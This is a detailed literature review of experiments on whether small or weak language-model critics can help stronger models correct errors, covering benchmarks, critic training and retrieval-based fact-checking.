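If Samanta and colleagues' nine checks had been independent, with the same individual rates, a majority vote would have detected about 88% of errors with a 14% false-alarm rate, instead of 70% and 30%. Averaging over different models and problems accounts for some of the shortfall, but a model that checks itself nine times also tends to repeat its mistakes. Using different models does not remove the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges.

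Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that Condorcet's two conditions, independent votes and better-than-chance voters, are in tension. For example, critics that learned the same misconception may vote independently once the question is fixed, but each is worse than chance on that question. Suppose each critic catches 90% of one half of the generator's errors and 30% of the other half. The average detection rate is 60%, which seems to satisfy the better-than-chance condition, but a majority of three catches 59.4% and a majority of nine about 55%. Adding critics makes the panel more reliable on errors that most critics already recognise and less reliable on the rest.

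### What counting votes leaves out

Besides a vote, a critique gives reasons and may propose another answer, and both can change the fix rate. When Polat and colleagues' program supplied the correct value with its flag, the models fixed 80% to 97% of the errors. When the researchers instead flagged formation energies because a model's repeated answers disagreed, without supplying a value, only 46% of the regenerated answers were correct. If a critic in the constructed example raised the fix rate to 90% by naming the right answer, the stronger model would fix 108 answers instead of 48, but weak critics will seldom manage that on closed-book questions.

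Telling a model only that its answer is wrong helps more when there are few options. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports a test in which models learned only whether their answers to four-option questions were right. A model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three will fix a third of its errors on average. Ruling out one answer to an open question about a person or a date leaves many more possibilities.

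Reasons may also help the reviser dismiss bad objections, which would lower the abandonment rate. This is the best argument for showing the reviser every critique. In the constructed example, though, acting on any objection beats requiring a majority only if the reviser abandons fewer than 7.5% of the right answers the critics flag.

Several objections together may have the opposite effect. If agreement among critics raised the abandonment rate from 30% to 60%, the majority rule would break 50 right answers while fixing 52, losing nearly all of its advantage. Agreement could also raise the fix rate, so the net effect depends on whether the reviser yields more often when the critics are right than when they are wrong.

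The reviser can also break an answer that no critic has questioned. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them without any outside input. When it also received material written by Mistral, it broke 100. Skipping the revision when too few critics object would prevent some of these errors.

B and H are averages over a particular mix of questions. Reitich used rates from one sample of arithmetic problems to predict accuracy on another. The predictions were off by an average of 0.8 points when both samples had the same mix of difficulty levels, and by 7.1 points when the second contained only one level.

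## Experiments that vary the size of the critic

Small models tend to be worse than large models at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 2024, *CriticBench* measured this difference by having each of 17 critic models label the same 3,825 answers as correct or wrong. The answers were to problems in maths, code, logic and general knowledge, including questions from AmbigNQ and HotpotQA. They came from eight models in the Llama, Vicuna and GPT families, and 51.6% were wrong.

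The score was an F1 that combines a critic's detection rate with its precision. With worked examples in the prompt, Vicuna-13b scored 46.05 and LLaMa-2-13b chat scored 47.79, while random guessing scored 50.80. At first glance these critics appear useless, which would fit the failure of the 13b critics in N-Critics.

The score makes these critics look worse than they were. Critics score higher if they flag a lot of answers, and one that called every answer wrong would get 68.1, well above GPT-3.5's 59.88. A critic that flags few answers scores badly even if its flags are justified. When the prompt had no examples and asked only for a verdict, Vicuna-13b flagged 22% of the answers and scored 40.99. Those two figures imply that it caught 29% of the wrong answers and flagged 14% of the right ones, so just over two thirds of its flags were justified. Its verdicts therefore carried some information,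 but not enough to help a good generator much. If 80% of the answers had been right instead of 48%, only a third of its flags would have been justified at the same two rates.

AmbigNQ and HotpotQA supplied 600 of the 1,129 questions in CriticBench's commonsense group. Both 13b models beat random guessing there by four or five points. But when the models corrected the answers using their own critiques, every model except GPT-4 lowered the accuracy. It fell from 56.0% to 43.5% with Vicuna-13b's corrections and to 44.1% with GPT-3.5's, while GPT-4's raised it to 60.0%. Since each critic was also the reviser, the losses may come from weak revising as much as from weak criticism.

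One result in CriticBench favours weak critics. Some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as that model judged its own, and a few did better. Self-judgement is a weak baseline, as Madaan and colleagues' maths results showed, but it is the relevant one if the generator would otherwise criticise itself.

### Changing one role at a time

Yang and colleagues varied the critic's size independently of the reviser's. They used Qwen3 models in six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 models in four, from 1 to 27 billion. In each experiment they kept two of the three roles at the largest size and varied the third. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scores as the model size in each role changed in the Qwen3 experiments. The first four gaps are in percentage points, and the last is on the scale GPT-4 used to rate how well a new sentence fitted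 a story.

| Task | What the score counts | Generator | Critic | Reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | Plans that satisfy every constraint | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| Summarising news | Reference highlights covered | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Cells filled in correctly | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Speeding up programs | Programs that are faster and still correct | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
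| Completing a story | GPT-4's rating | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

The critic's size mattered least on every task, and the Gemma models showed the same pattern. Changing the critic's size still moved scores by nine points on meeting planning, which is a sizeable difference, and on news summaries it moved them almost as much as changing the generator's size did.

Yang and colleagues also compared using the 0.6B critic with having the reviser rewrite the draft without a critique. The critic added about 4 to 11 points on average, depending on the task. Each average covers generators or revisers of all six sizes, so it does not isolate the case most relevant here, a 0.6B critic with a 32B model as both generator and reviser. The gain is also measured against the rewrite without a critique, not the first draft. If that rewrite makes the draft worse, adding a critique can give a better result than the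 rewrite alone but no improvement over the first draft.

To find out why size mattered so little, the researchers scored critiques by hand, from 1 for fundamentally misleading to 5 for correct and complete. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the 0.6B critic's critiques scored at least 3, meaning they did not mislead, compared with 70% of the 32B critic's. If each percentage is based on 50 critiques, the difference is three critiques. When the large critic gave misleading advice, the small one usually did too.

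The large critic's main advantage was that it found more errors. In one example, a plan gave Ronald 60 minutes when he needed 75, and started Nancy's meeting at 10:50, though she was free only from 11:15. Both critics flagged the short meeting, but only the 32B critic flagged Nancy's start time.

A critic can catch Ronald's problem by subtracting one time from another. The prompts for the other tasks also contain what a critic needs, whether that is the article, the clues, the program or the rest of the story, so none of the five tasks requires a model to recall facts. The news summaries come closest to a test of facts, but they are scored on how many of the reference highlights they cover, with no penalty for adding false statements. A 0.6B model has memorised far fewer facts than a 32B model, so critic size would probably matter more on closed-book questions.

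The set-up may also have hidden some of the large critic's advantage. Yang and colleagues capped every output at 700 tokens, or roughly 500 words, which leaves a large critic little room to reason. They also ran only one round, so the reviser never got a second critique that might have covered what it had missed. Because they used one critic at a time, the experiments don't test whether several small critics together would find the errors that a large one finds.

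### What the reviser can do with the advice

The reviser's size had the largest effect in the Qwen3 experiments, and small revisers often made the output worse. Yang and colleagues tested six reviser sizes on five tasks, with a 32B generator and critic. The final output was worse than the first draft in 12 of the 30 combinations, and all 12 had a reviser of 8B parameters or fewer.

They then read 50 failures of the 0.6B reviser. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser changed parts of the draft that had been correct. In the other nine, the critique was misleading and the 0.6B reviser followed it, whereas the 32B reviser ignored it. All 50 were cases in which the 32B reviser had done better than the small one, so they can't show how often a strong reviser follows a misleading critique.

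CriticBench supports the same conclusion. In one of its tests, models tried to correct only wrong answers, so false alarms could do no harm. LLaMa-2-13b chat fixed about 8% of them and GPT-4 about 51%. Each model worked from its own critique, so some of the difference may come from the critiques, but a gap that wide suggests that a small model often cannot repair an answer even when the answer is known to be wrong. This favors using weak models only as critics, because the strong model then does the rewriting, where size matters most.

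Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared the effects of using a larger critic and a larger reviser on 1,000 writing tasks. Other models scored the texts out of 10. Final scores were 0.02 to 0.15 points higher with a 32B or 70B critic than with an 8B one. Keeping the critique the same and using a larger reviser raised scores by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

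They also found that a larger critic's advice can be harder to carry out. A judge model rated the 32B critic's comments above the 8B critic's, yet Qwen3 revisers with 4 and 8 billion parameters followed them less closely. For a martial-arts story, the 8B critic's advice was to add a rival character and give the mentor a bigger part, and the reviser made most of the changes. The 32B critic's advice was to redesign the story to connect its symbols, the villain's motives, the climax and the ending. The same reviser followed only a few isolated suggestions, and its score for following the advice dropped from 8.75 to 3.50. On average, these revisers still wrote slightly better texts with the larger critic, though the harder advice reduced the benefit. A 32B reviser followed both critics about equally well.

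Correcting a fact is much simpler, since it usually means replacing one name or date with another. Even a modest reviser can do that if it accepts the correction. A large critic's extra knowledge should therefore be easier to incorporate into the final answer on factual questions than its literary advice was here, which is another reason to expect critic size to matter more for facts.

### Weak critics for models that already reason well

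Jin and colleagues paired a weak critic with a strong generator that revises its own answers. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised Phi-4-14B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and both models could reason at length before answering.

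The researchers ran the loop up to 16 times per question and reported pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k final answers was right. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. If every attempt is independent and has the same probability p of being right, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For larger k, variety can raise the score as well as accuracy, because only one attempt has to be right. Guessing at random among four options gives a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@16 of 99%, higher than any method in the table below. A critic that only made the strong model's answers more varied could therefore raise pass@16 without making any single answer more likely to be right. Someone who doesn't know the right answer also can't tell which of the 16 attempts to use.

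The table gives the GPQA results in per cent. In the last three rows, Jin and colleagues took one critique from the first k runs and reused it for all k answers.

| Phi-4-14B on GPQA Diamond | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 50.51 | 62.12 | 74.75 | 81.31 | 83.84 |
| A new critique for each answer | 51.99 | 66.67 | 77.27 | 86.36 | 90.40 |
| One random critique, reused | 51.99 | 61.62 | 72.22 | 82.83 | 87.37 |
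| The best critique, reused | 51.52 | 66.16 | 80.30 | 87.37 | 92.42 |
| The worst critique, reused | 51.52 | 61.11 | 68.18 | 80.81 | 83.33 |

At k = 1 the weak critic added 1.5 points, or about three questions, which could easily be chance. The gain was 6.6 points at k = 16, where variety among the answers matters most. GPQA depends more on recalled knowledge than the other two tests do, although it also requires reasoning, so its small gain in accuracy at k = 1 is the most relevant figure for factual answers. On the AIME problems pass@1 rose from 71.67% to 75.00%, a difference of two problems. The critic there was far weaker than the generator, scoring 40.00% when it solved the problems itself, but it did no visible harm.

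On IFEval, by contrast, pass@1 rose from 61.61% to 72.11%. That gain is too large to be chance, but it is unclear how much of it is due to the critic. Jin and colleagues ran no control in which the strong model revised its answer without a critique. The requirements are in the prompt, so the model might have noticed a missing title or an extra paragraph just by checking its answer again. Even with the worst critiques, pass@1 was 68.29%.

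The IFEval scores at k = 1 are also odd. A single run gives only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst choices should all score the same, but they scored 73.81%, 71.29% and 68.29%. Either the scores are based on more than one run, despite the label, or repeating a revision can change the score by several points.

The worst critique left GPQA scores below those for no critique at every budget from 2 to 16 answers. Misleading advice is one cause. Another is that reusing a critique makes the answers more alike, which lowers pass@k whatever the critique contains. A random critique also scored below no critique at k = 2 and k = 4. The worst critique scored between 0.5 and 4 points below the random one, but part of that gap came from how Jin and colleagues selected the critiques. They chose a worst critique that had already turned a right answer wrong and a best critique that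 had turned a wrong answer right, then counted those answers again in the test. Picking the critiques required the answer key, so nobody could reproduce the best critique's results in practice.

Differences in compute also complicate the comparison. Each run of the loop calls the strong model twice, once to answer and once to revise. Those two calls could instead produce two direct answers.

On GPQA, two direct answers included a correct one 62.12% of the time, compared with 51.99% for one run of the loop, and direct answers stayed ahead until the comparison reached 16 answers against eight runs. On AIME, direct answers were ahead or level throughout. On IFEval, the loop did better at every number of attempts. This count favors direct answers, because someone still has to choose between them, but it shows how much of the loop's apparent benefit on GPQA and AIME, the two harder tests, could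 come from an extra attempt.

Jin and colleagues also used weak critiques to train the strong model. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was right and a separate check found the critique relevant and useful. They then trained the strong model to give, without seeing any critique, the answer it would have given after reading a good one. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 GPQA questions held out of training, accuracy with a smaller pair of Qwen3 models rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

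Applying the filter requires knowing which revised answers are right. A supervisor who has that information isn't really weak, and the strong model may have learned partly from the answer key through the filter. A control that trained the strong model on its own correct answers, without a critic, would separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of the filter.

### Training small critics

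If untrained small critics are mediocre, training might improve them. The strongest evidence for this comes from mathematics. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model to examine solutions step by step, then had it criticise the solutions of a 72B model from the same series. The 72B model initially solved 385 of 500 problems, then revised only the solutions that the critic marked as wrong.

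| Critic for the 72B generator | Wrong answers fixed (of 115) | Right answers broken (of 385) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.0% |
| 7B model before training | 8 | 12 | 76.2% |
| 7B model after training | 35 | 10 | 82.0% |
| 7B DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model | 37 | 5 | 83.4% |

Training the critic helped because the generator then corrected more than four times as many wrong answers, while it changed about as many right answers to wrong ones as before. The ratio of the beneficial to the harmful revision rate rose from 2.2 to 11.7. At 77% accuracy, revisions break even at a ratio of 3.3, so the critic went from slightly harmful to clearly useful.

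In the last row, the reasoning model often did not stop at the first error as instructed, but solved the problem itself. The generator could then copy the answer, so that row's result reflects the benefit of a second solver as well as that of a critic.

The trained critic was also better at critiquing than the 72B model it was correcting, so it is hard to call it weak. On six tests of finding the first error in a solution, it averaged 67.1 after training, compared with 34.1 before and 54.6 for the 72B model. Unlike with CriticBench's F1, a critic that flags everything gets no credit on this score. The 72B model wrote the 4,500 long critiques used at the start of training, and people had labelled the individual steps of the solutions used afterwards. A weak supervisor might not have this help. Training on labels that the researchers generated automatically worked nearly as well, with an average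 of 63.5, but still required problems with known answers.

The trained critic could also be confidently wrong. *DeepCritic* presents one of its critiques as an example of careful analysis, but the critique rejects a true statement. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square, y², that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers, and the solution states that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The critic argues at length that y need only be even, but it overlooks that the smallest of the integers, x, is even. The sum is 4x + 12, so (y/2)² = x + 3. Since x is even, y/2 must be odd, which makes y − 2 and y + 2 divisible by 4. A reviser might well find such a detailed objection more convincing than a vague one.

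Training can also fail when the critic is too small. Wang (2026) mentions in *TraceForge* that a smaller critic, trained to tell real reasoning traces from generated ones, learned shortcuts and gave the larger generator nothing to learn from. Wang gives no figures, though, and the critic judged whether traces were real, not whether they were correct.

Kim and colleagues trained an 8B critic with a reward that depended on whether a comment identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether that part of the text improved. The reviser was also an 8B model, so the critic was not weaker, but they included the controls that Jin and colleagues lacked. The first drafts scored 72.33 out of 100. Revising with no critique raised the score by 0.97 points, compared with 1.49 for a critique from an untrained 120B model and 2.78 for one from the trained 8B critic. When the reviser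 received one of the trained critic's comments on a different text, the gain was only 0.55. The content of the critique therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and training made up for a fifteenfold difference in size.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, used a simpler reward of the same kind. A critic wrote four critiques of each answer, the generator wrote five revisions for each critique, and a 72B judge compared every revision with the original answer. The critic's reward increased with how often the judge preferred the revision. They trained five critics this way, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

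Their test included answers from LLaMA-3-70B, a generator they had left out of training. GPT-4 compared the revised answers with the first ones, and a tie counted as half a win. LLaMA-3-70B's revisions scored 87.5% without any critique, between 71% and 83% with critiques from the untrained small critics, and between 89% and 94% with critiques from the trained ones. With LLaMA-3-70B's own critiques, the revisions scored 85.5%, which was also lower than with no critique.

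This conflicts with the Qwen3 experiments, in which even a 0.6B critic beat a blind rewrite. The tasks differ, and most of the Qwen3 pipelines behind those averages had a smaller generator or reviser. A 70B model revising a 70B model's answer needs less guidance, and following it may do more harm. The critics' training also mattered. When Yu and colleagues trained the same critics to write critiques that a judge rated highly, without taking the revisions into account, LLaMA-3-70B's revisions scored only 80% to 85%.

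A revised answer can be preferred without being more accurate, so the accuracy results of Yu and colleagues are reported separately here. Three of their tests have questions that models answer from memory: MMLU, which consists of exam questions in dozens of subjects, TruthfulQA and GPQA Diamond. The scores below are averages over five generators, from LLaMA-2-7B to LLaMA-3-70B. The critic was LLaMA-2-7B, the weakest of the five, so it was always correcting a stronger model except when it corrected its own answers.

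| Average accuracy of five generators | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 52.5% | 49.1% | 27.7% |
| Revised without a critique | 54.8% | 52.4% | 29.6% |
| Revised after the untrained 7B critic | 57.0% | 48.3% | 27.5% |
| Revised after the trained 7B critic | 63.2% | 55.0% | 28.8% |

Of the experiments on critic size, this one comes closest to testing whether a weak critic can correct recalled facts. Its results are better than one would expect from the failure of the 13b critics in N-Critics. The untrained critic helped on MMLU but slightly hurt on TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions that a small model is likely to share. The trained critic helped on both. Yu and colleagues had trained it on factual questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA as well as on reasoning problems.

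How the trained critic helped is harder to determine. The reward did not distinguish between pointing out a fault and naming the right option, and naming an option is easy when the question lists them. The averages also don't show whether the 70B generators gained as much as the small ones, which are closer in size to the 7B critic. On GPQA Diamond, where the questions are hardest and guessing would score 25%, revising with the trained critic's feedback raised accuracy about one point above that of the first answers, and revising without a critique did slightly better.

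## Experiments with several critics and a source document

*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several critics that could check a text against a document instead of relying on memory. The main critics, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were among the strongest models of 2024, so the main experiments don't test weak critics. The appendices come closer, with one test that pairs GPT-4o with a small model and another that removes the document.

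### Detecting unsupported sentences

Wan and colleagues worked mostly with short summaries of interviews (from a collection called MediaSum) and of meetings (MeetingBank), and tried to make them more faithful to the transcripts. They used three steps from *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024):

- Detect: a model reads the document and one sentence of the summary, and decides whether the document supports the sentence.
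- Criticise: for each flagged sentence, a model points to the unsupported words, explains what is wrong and suggests a fix.
- Revise: a model rewrites the summary in the light of the critiques, changing as little as possible.

For each step, the experiments compared one model working alone, two copies of the same model, and GPT-4o together with Claude. When two detectors disagreed, each read the other's verdict and reasons and answered again, for at most ten rounds.

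Human annotators had already marked the unsupported sentences, which provided an answer key for the detection step. The score is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching errors and to leaving good sentences alone:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

Guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | MediaSum | MeetingBank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude | 72.7% | 77.7% |
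| Two copies of GPT-4o | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| Two copies of Claude | 72.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 74.3% | 80.2% |

Adding a second copy of the same model made almost no difference on MediaSum and slightly lowered the score on MeetingBank. Two different models together scored 1.6 and 2.5 points higher than the better one alone. Each test had only about 325 sentences, so gains of that size could be chance, though the score rose in both tests.

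Large gains were unlikely because the detectors seldom disagreed. Two models gave the same verdict before any discussion on 751 of 813 sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 76.2%. They therefore often made the same mistakes, which discussion could not correct. On the 50 sentences where they agreed after one exchange, balanced accuracy was 52.7%, barely better than guessing. Agreement that models reach through discussion seems to be much weaker evidence that a verdict is correct than agreement they reach separately.

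### Choosing a critique or merging several

When Wan and colleagues had several critiques of the same sentence, they tried having the models choose the best one and having each model rewrite its critique after reading the others. They tried both methods on the revised summaries too. GPT-4o judged whether each critique described the error that the human annotator had described. The last two columns give the faithfulness of the revised summaries according to an automatic checker.

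| Pair of models | Right error described, choosing | Right error described, rewriting | Revised summary, choosing | Revised summary, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 69.5% | 62.1% | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Two copies of Claude | 68.3% | 67.5% | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 68.9% | 66.1% | 83.4 | 81.4 |

Choosing a critique worked better than rewriting critiques in five of the six comparisons. Rewritten critiques were also worse than those of a single model, which described the right error 67.1% (GPT-4o) or 68.3% (Claude) of the time. Rewriting probably does worse because it can carry a false objection from a bad critique into a good one, whereas choosing discards the bad critique entirely.

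A larger panel of critics would give the models more critiques to choose from, and therefore more chances to choose badly. In a separate test, the models had to pick the one faithful summary from a set. With the fewest unfaithful alternatives, GPT-4o and Claude together succeeded 92.3% of the time on MediaSum and 81.3% on MeetingBank. With the most, they succeeded 45.5% and 62.5% of the time, and Claude alone did better on MediaSum. Judging by the percentages, each collection probably had only about 30 sets, so small differences mean little, but the drop on MediaSum is large.

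The models had more trouble finding errors than describing them. When Wan and colleagues used the human labels to tell the critics which sentences were unsupported, GPT-4o described the right error 95.1% of the time and Claude 98.5%. When the critics relied on the models' own detection step, that step missed about 29% of the errors, which accounts for nearly all of the failures in the table's choosing column.

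### How much the extra models added

The final recipe uses GPT-4o and Claude together as detectors, two copies of Claude to write and choose critiques, and two copies of GPT-4o to write and choose revisions. Wan and colleagues tested it on both collections and on UltraChat, a set of summaries they had not used to design the recipe, and scored the results with the automatic checker.

| Procedure | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
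|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o revises, with no detection or critique | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o does all three steps | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o do all three steps | 79.9 | 87.0 | 79.9 |
| Final recipe | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

When GPT-4o was asked to fix any inconsistencies without first looking for them sentence by sentence, the MeetingBank score fell by more than five points, even though the model had the transcript. Splitting the work into steps raised the score instead.

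GPT-4o alone achieved most of the recipe's improvement (60% on MediaSum, 74% on UltraChat and 85% on MeetingBank). The recipe scored between 0.8 and 3.2 points higher than GPT-4o alone, but the difference was not statistically significant on any of the three datasets. The recipe's improvement over the original UltraChat summaries was also not statistically significant on this metric.

When every model took part in every step, adding a third model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised the average score on MediaSum and MeetingBank from 83.5 to 84.2. The recipe scored 84.9 with two models and 84.7 with Gemini as an additional detector. Assigning each step to the models that did it best helped at least as much as adding a third model.

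### The checker behind the scores

The automatic checker is a 770-million-parameter model from *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024). Given a document and a sentence, it returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 normally means that the document supports the sentence. The task is hard because a sentence can be accurate except for one part. In one of the paper's examples, a summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source interview, the expert accepted the point about weather and disputed only the one about labour.

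To teach the model to check every part of a claim, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in the claim followed only from two sentences combined. Removing one of the two left a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. They also made examples from real documents by removing sentences one at a time. After training on 14,000 examples of both kinds, plus 21,000 from an older dataset, the model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% across ten test sets. GPT-4 scored 75.3% but cost more than 400 times as much.

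MiniCheck, which graded the final summaries, matches GPT-4 but still makes many errors. On the sentences from Wan and colleagues' detection test, it scored 72.8% for MediaSum and 69.8% for MeetingBank, while GPT-4o and Claude together scored 74.3% and 80.2%. MiniCheck was therefore less accurate than the detectors that helped produce the summaries.

Random mistakes by the checker would make a real improvement look smaller, but wouldn't create a false one. At a balanced accuracy of 70%, a real rise of 10 points in the share of supported sentences would appear as a rise of 4. I would worry more about mistakes that depend on wording, because a reviser that copies the transcript's phrases might get a sentence marked as supported without removing the error. The score also doesn't measure what a summary leaves out, so deleting a doubtful sentence can raise it as much as correcting one.

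GPT-4 also rated the summaries from 1 to 5. The recipe scored 4.4, 3.9 and 4.3 on the three sets, and GPT-4o alone scored 4.4, 4.0 and 4.1, so the extra models made a clear difference only on UltraChat. Human ratings of 25 revised summaries agreed moderately with GPT-4's (rank correlation 0.46).

### The same critics without a document

Wan and colleagues also revised long answers to questions from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. In one version, the models received supporting passages for 100 answers. In the other, they received no passages, and a different tool, VeriScore, extracted and checked the factual claims in each answer. The two columns use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

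| Procedure | With passages (MiniCheck) | From memory (VeriScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 76.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o does all three steps | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| Claude detects and criticises, GPT-4o revises | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o do all three steps | 79.1 | 71.0 |
| Final recipe | 82.0 | 70.2 |

The recipe did best when the models were given passages, but when they answered from memory it did worst of the four procedures, and GPT-4o alone did best. The differences between the from-memory scores are too small to show that extra critics did harm, but nothing suggests that they helped. Of the results in *MAMM-Refine*, the from-memory result bears most directly on recalled facts, and it comes from critics much stronger than the ones at issue here.

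The original answers came from data collected for WebGPT, a 2021 system, so the rise from 62.8 to 71.9 came from a much newer model, GPT-4o, rewriting an old model's text. GPT-4o might have improved its own answers far less, so the rise may not mean that critique from memory helps in general. GPT-4o also extracted and verified the claims for VeriScore, so the scores may have favoured the procedures that relied on GPT-4o most.

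### Small critics that can read the document

To test a weaker partner, Wan and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.1-8B on MediaSum. Llama detected unsupported sentences with a balanced accuracy of 62.2%, GPT-4o with 72.1%, and the pair with 71.1%. When the two disagreed, Llama switched to GPT-4o's answer about 82% of the time. In the other 18%, GPT-4o accepted a wrong answer from Llama. Wan and colleagues mention no case in which Llama corrected GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o usually kept its answer, adding Llama lowered its balanced accuracy by only one percentage point.

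Wadhwa and colleagues ran a test closer to the usual loop. MiniCheck flagged the faulty sentences, one of four critics with 7 or 13 billion parameters criticised them, and GPT-4 revised the summary. They also had GPT-4 revise the flagged summaries without a critique. The figures are average gains in factual consistency, which GPT-4 rated on a five-point scale.

| Critique that GPT-4 received | MediaSum | UltraChat |
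|---|---|---|
| None | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| From Shepherd (13B) | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| From UltraCM (13B) | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| From SelFee (7B) | +0.17 | +0.44 |
| From SelFee (13B) | +0.24 | +0.40 |
| From GPT-4 itself | +0.53 | +0.21 |

On MediaSum, GPT-4 did better with no critique than with comments from any of the small critics. On UltraChat, the two SelFee critics appear to do best, but when scored by a second automatic checker, their revisions improved less than revisions made without a critique. Wadhwa and colleagues observed that these critics focused on missing details even when asked about factual errors. The critics were trained to comment on overall quality, so better-suited critics of the same size might help more.

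Small critics also had trouble noticing errors. Wadhwa and colleagues trained critics with 7 and 8 billion parameters to write "no error" about sound sentences and a critique about faulty ones. These critics wrote "no error" about 99% of the sentences in which people had found an error. Other copies were trained only to criticise sentences already known to be faulty. When MiniCheck picked out the sentences, these copies described 58% of the errors correctly. GPT-4 described 61% correctly in the same arrangement, and MiniCheck had missed most of the remaining errors. Even a Llama 3 8B without this training reached 56%.

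These results suggest using a specialised checker to find the faulty sentence and a small model to explain what is wrong with it. The advantage may not hold for every error. When Wan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1-8B the sentences that people had flagged, it described the right error only 67.2% of the time, compared with 95.1% for GPT-4o. The errors that MiniCheck catches may also be easier to explain.

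### A trained critic for single claims

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained FENCE, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to judge one claim at a time. Given a claim and some documents, FENCE writes a short explanation and then labels the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify from those documents. To check when the actor Chadwick Boseman was born, for example, it might receive a Wikipedia passage, a search result and an entry from Google's database of facts.

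Xie and colleagues built the training data from claims that people had labelled. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote an explanation and a verdict for each claim, and the researchers kept the explanation only if the verdict matched the human label. They used the same filter when they added documents from the three search tools. On the ten test sets from *MiniCheck*, balanced accuracy rose from 66.4% before training to 71.8% after training on the human labels alone, 73.7% with explanations added and 74.7% with the extra documents too. The 70B Llama 3 scored 72.6%.

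When given the evidence, a trained 8B critic judged claims slightly better than a model almost nine times its size and about as well as GPT-4. It did no better than MiniCheck, an even smaller model, but MiniCheck gives no reasons that a reviser could use.

Xie and colleagues used FENCE to prepare training data for generators, not to correct answers to users' questions in real time. When FENCE rejected a claim, they asked the generator, without giving it any documents, whether the claim was true. If it replied "unknown", they deleted the claim to avoid teaching the model to state obscure facts it had barely learned. Otherwise, they corrected the claim. After training, the share of correct facts in biographies by Llama 3 8B rose from 51.0% to 65.4%. Correcting every false claim instead of deleting the obscure ones gave 64.4%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method.

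### Critics that search for their own evidence

Most questions come without a document, so a practical system has to find one. *AlignRAG* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave both the generator and the critic the five best matches from Wikipedia for each question. The critic was a trained Llama 3.1-8B, and the largest generator was Qwen2.5-14B. The critic was slightly weaker than this generator. Given the same documents and no critique, the Llama model averaged 57.7% on five sets of factual questions and the Qwen model averaged 59.2%.

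| Qwen2.5-14B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| From memory | 45.4% |
| With documents | 59.2% |
| With documents and its own critique | 60.7% |
| With documents and the trained 8B critic | 62.8% |

The weaker critic added 3.6 points, and accuracy rose on all five sets. This is the clearest case so far of a weaker critic improving a stronger model's factual answers, though the documents added almost four times as much. An untrained 8B critic also helped, but less. An 8B critic that Wei and colleagues trained on critiques prepared with a 72B model did better than the 72B model did as an untrained critic.

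Some of the benefit may come from the critic's familiarity with these kinds of questions, since it had trained on 2,000 from each of the five sets. But it also beat self-critique on two sets it had not trained on, by 11 to 12 points when the generator was Qwen2.5-7B. As with N-Critics, some of the benefit may come from answers the critic supplied rather than faults it found. Wei and colleagues warn that the critiques get worse when no retrieved document is relevant, which is most likely with obscure facts.

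Longer answers need a search for each claim. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) split each answer into claims, searched Google for each one, and used the passages that supported or contradicted it to estimate how likely it was to be true. The reviser then received the doubtful claims and the evidence against them. With Llama 3.3 70B in every role, the share of supported claims in a set of everyday explanations rose from 78% to 97%. It rose to 95% when the model rewrote the answers from memory, without the evidence, perhaps because it had seen similar forum posts in training. On biographies, where fewer facts are common knowledge, rewriting from memory helped much less than using evidence, and it lowered the share of supported claims for two of the four models tested.

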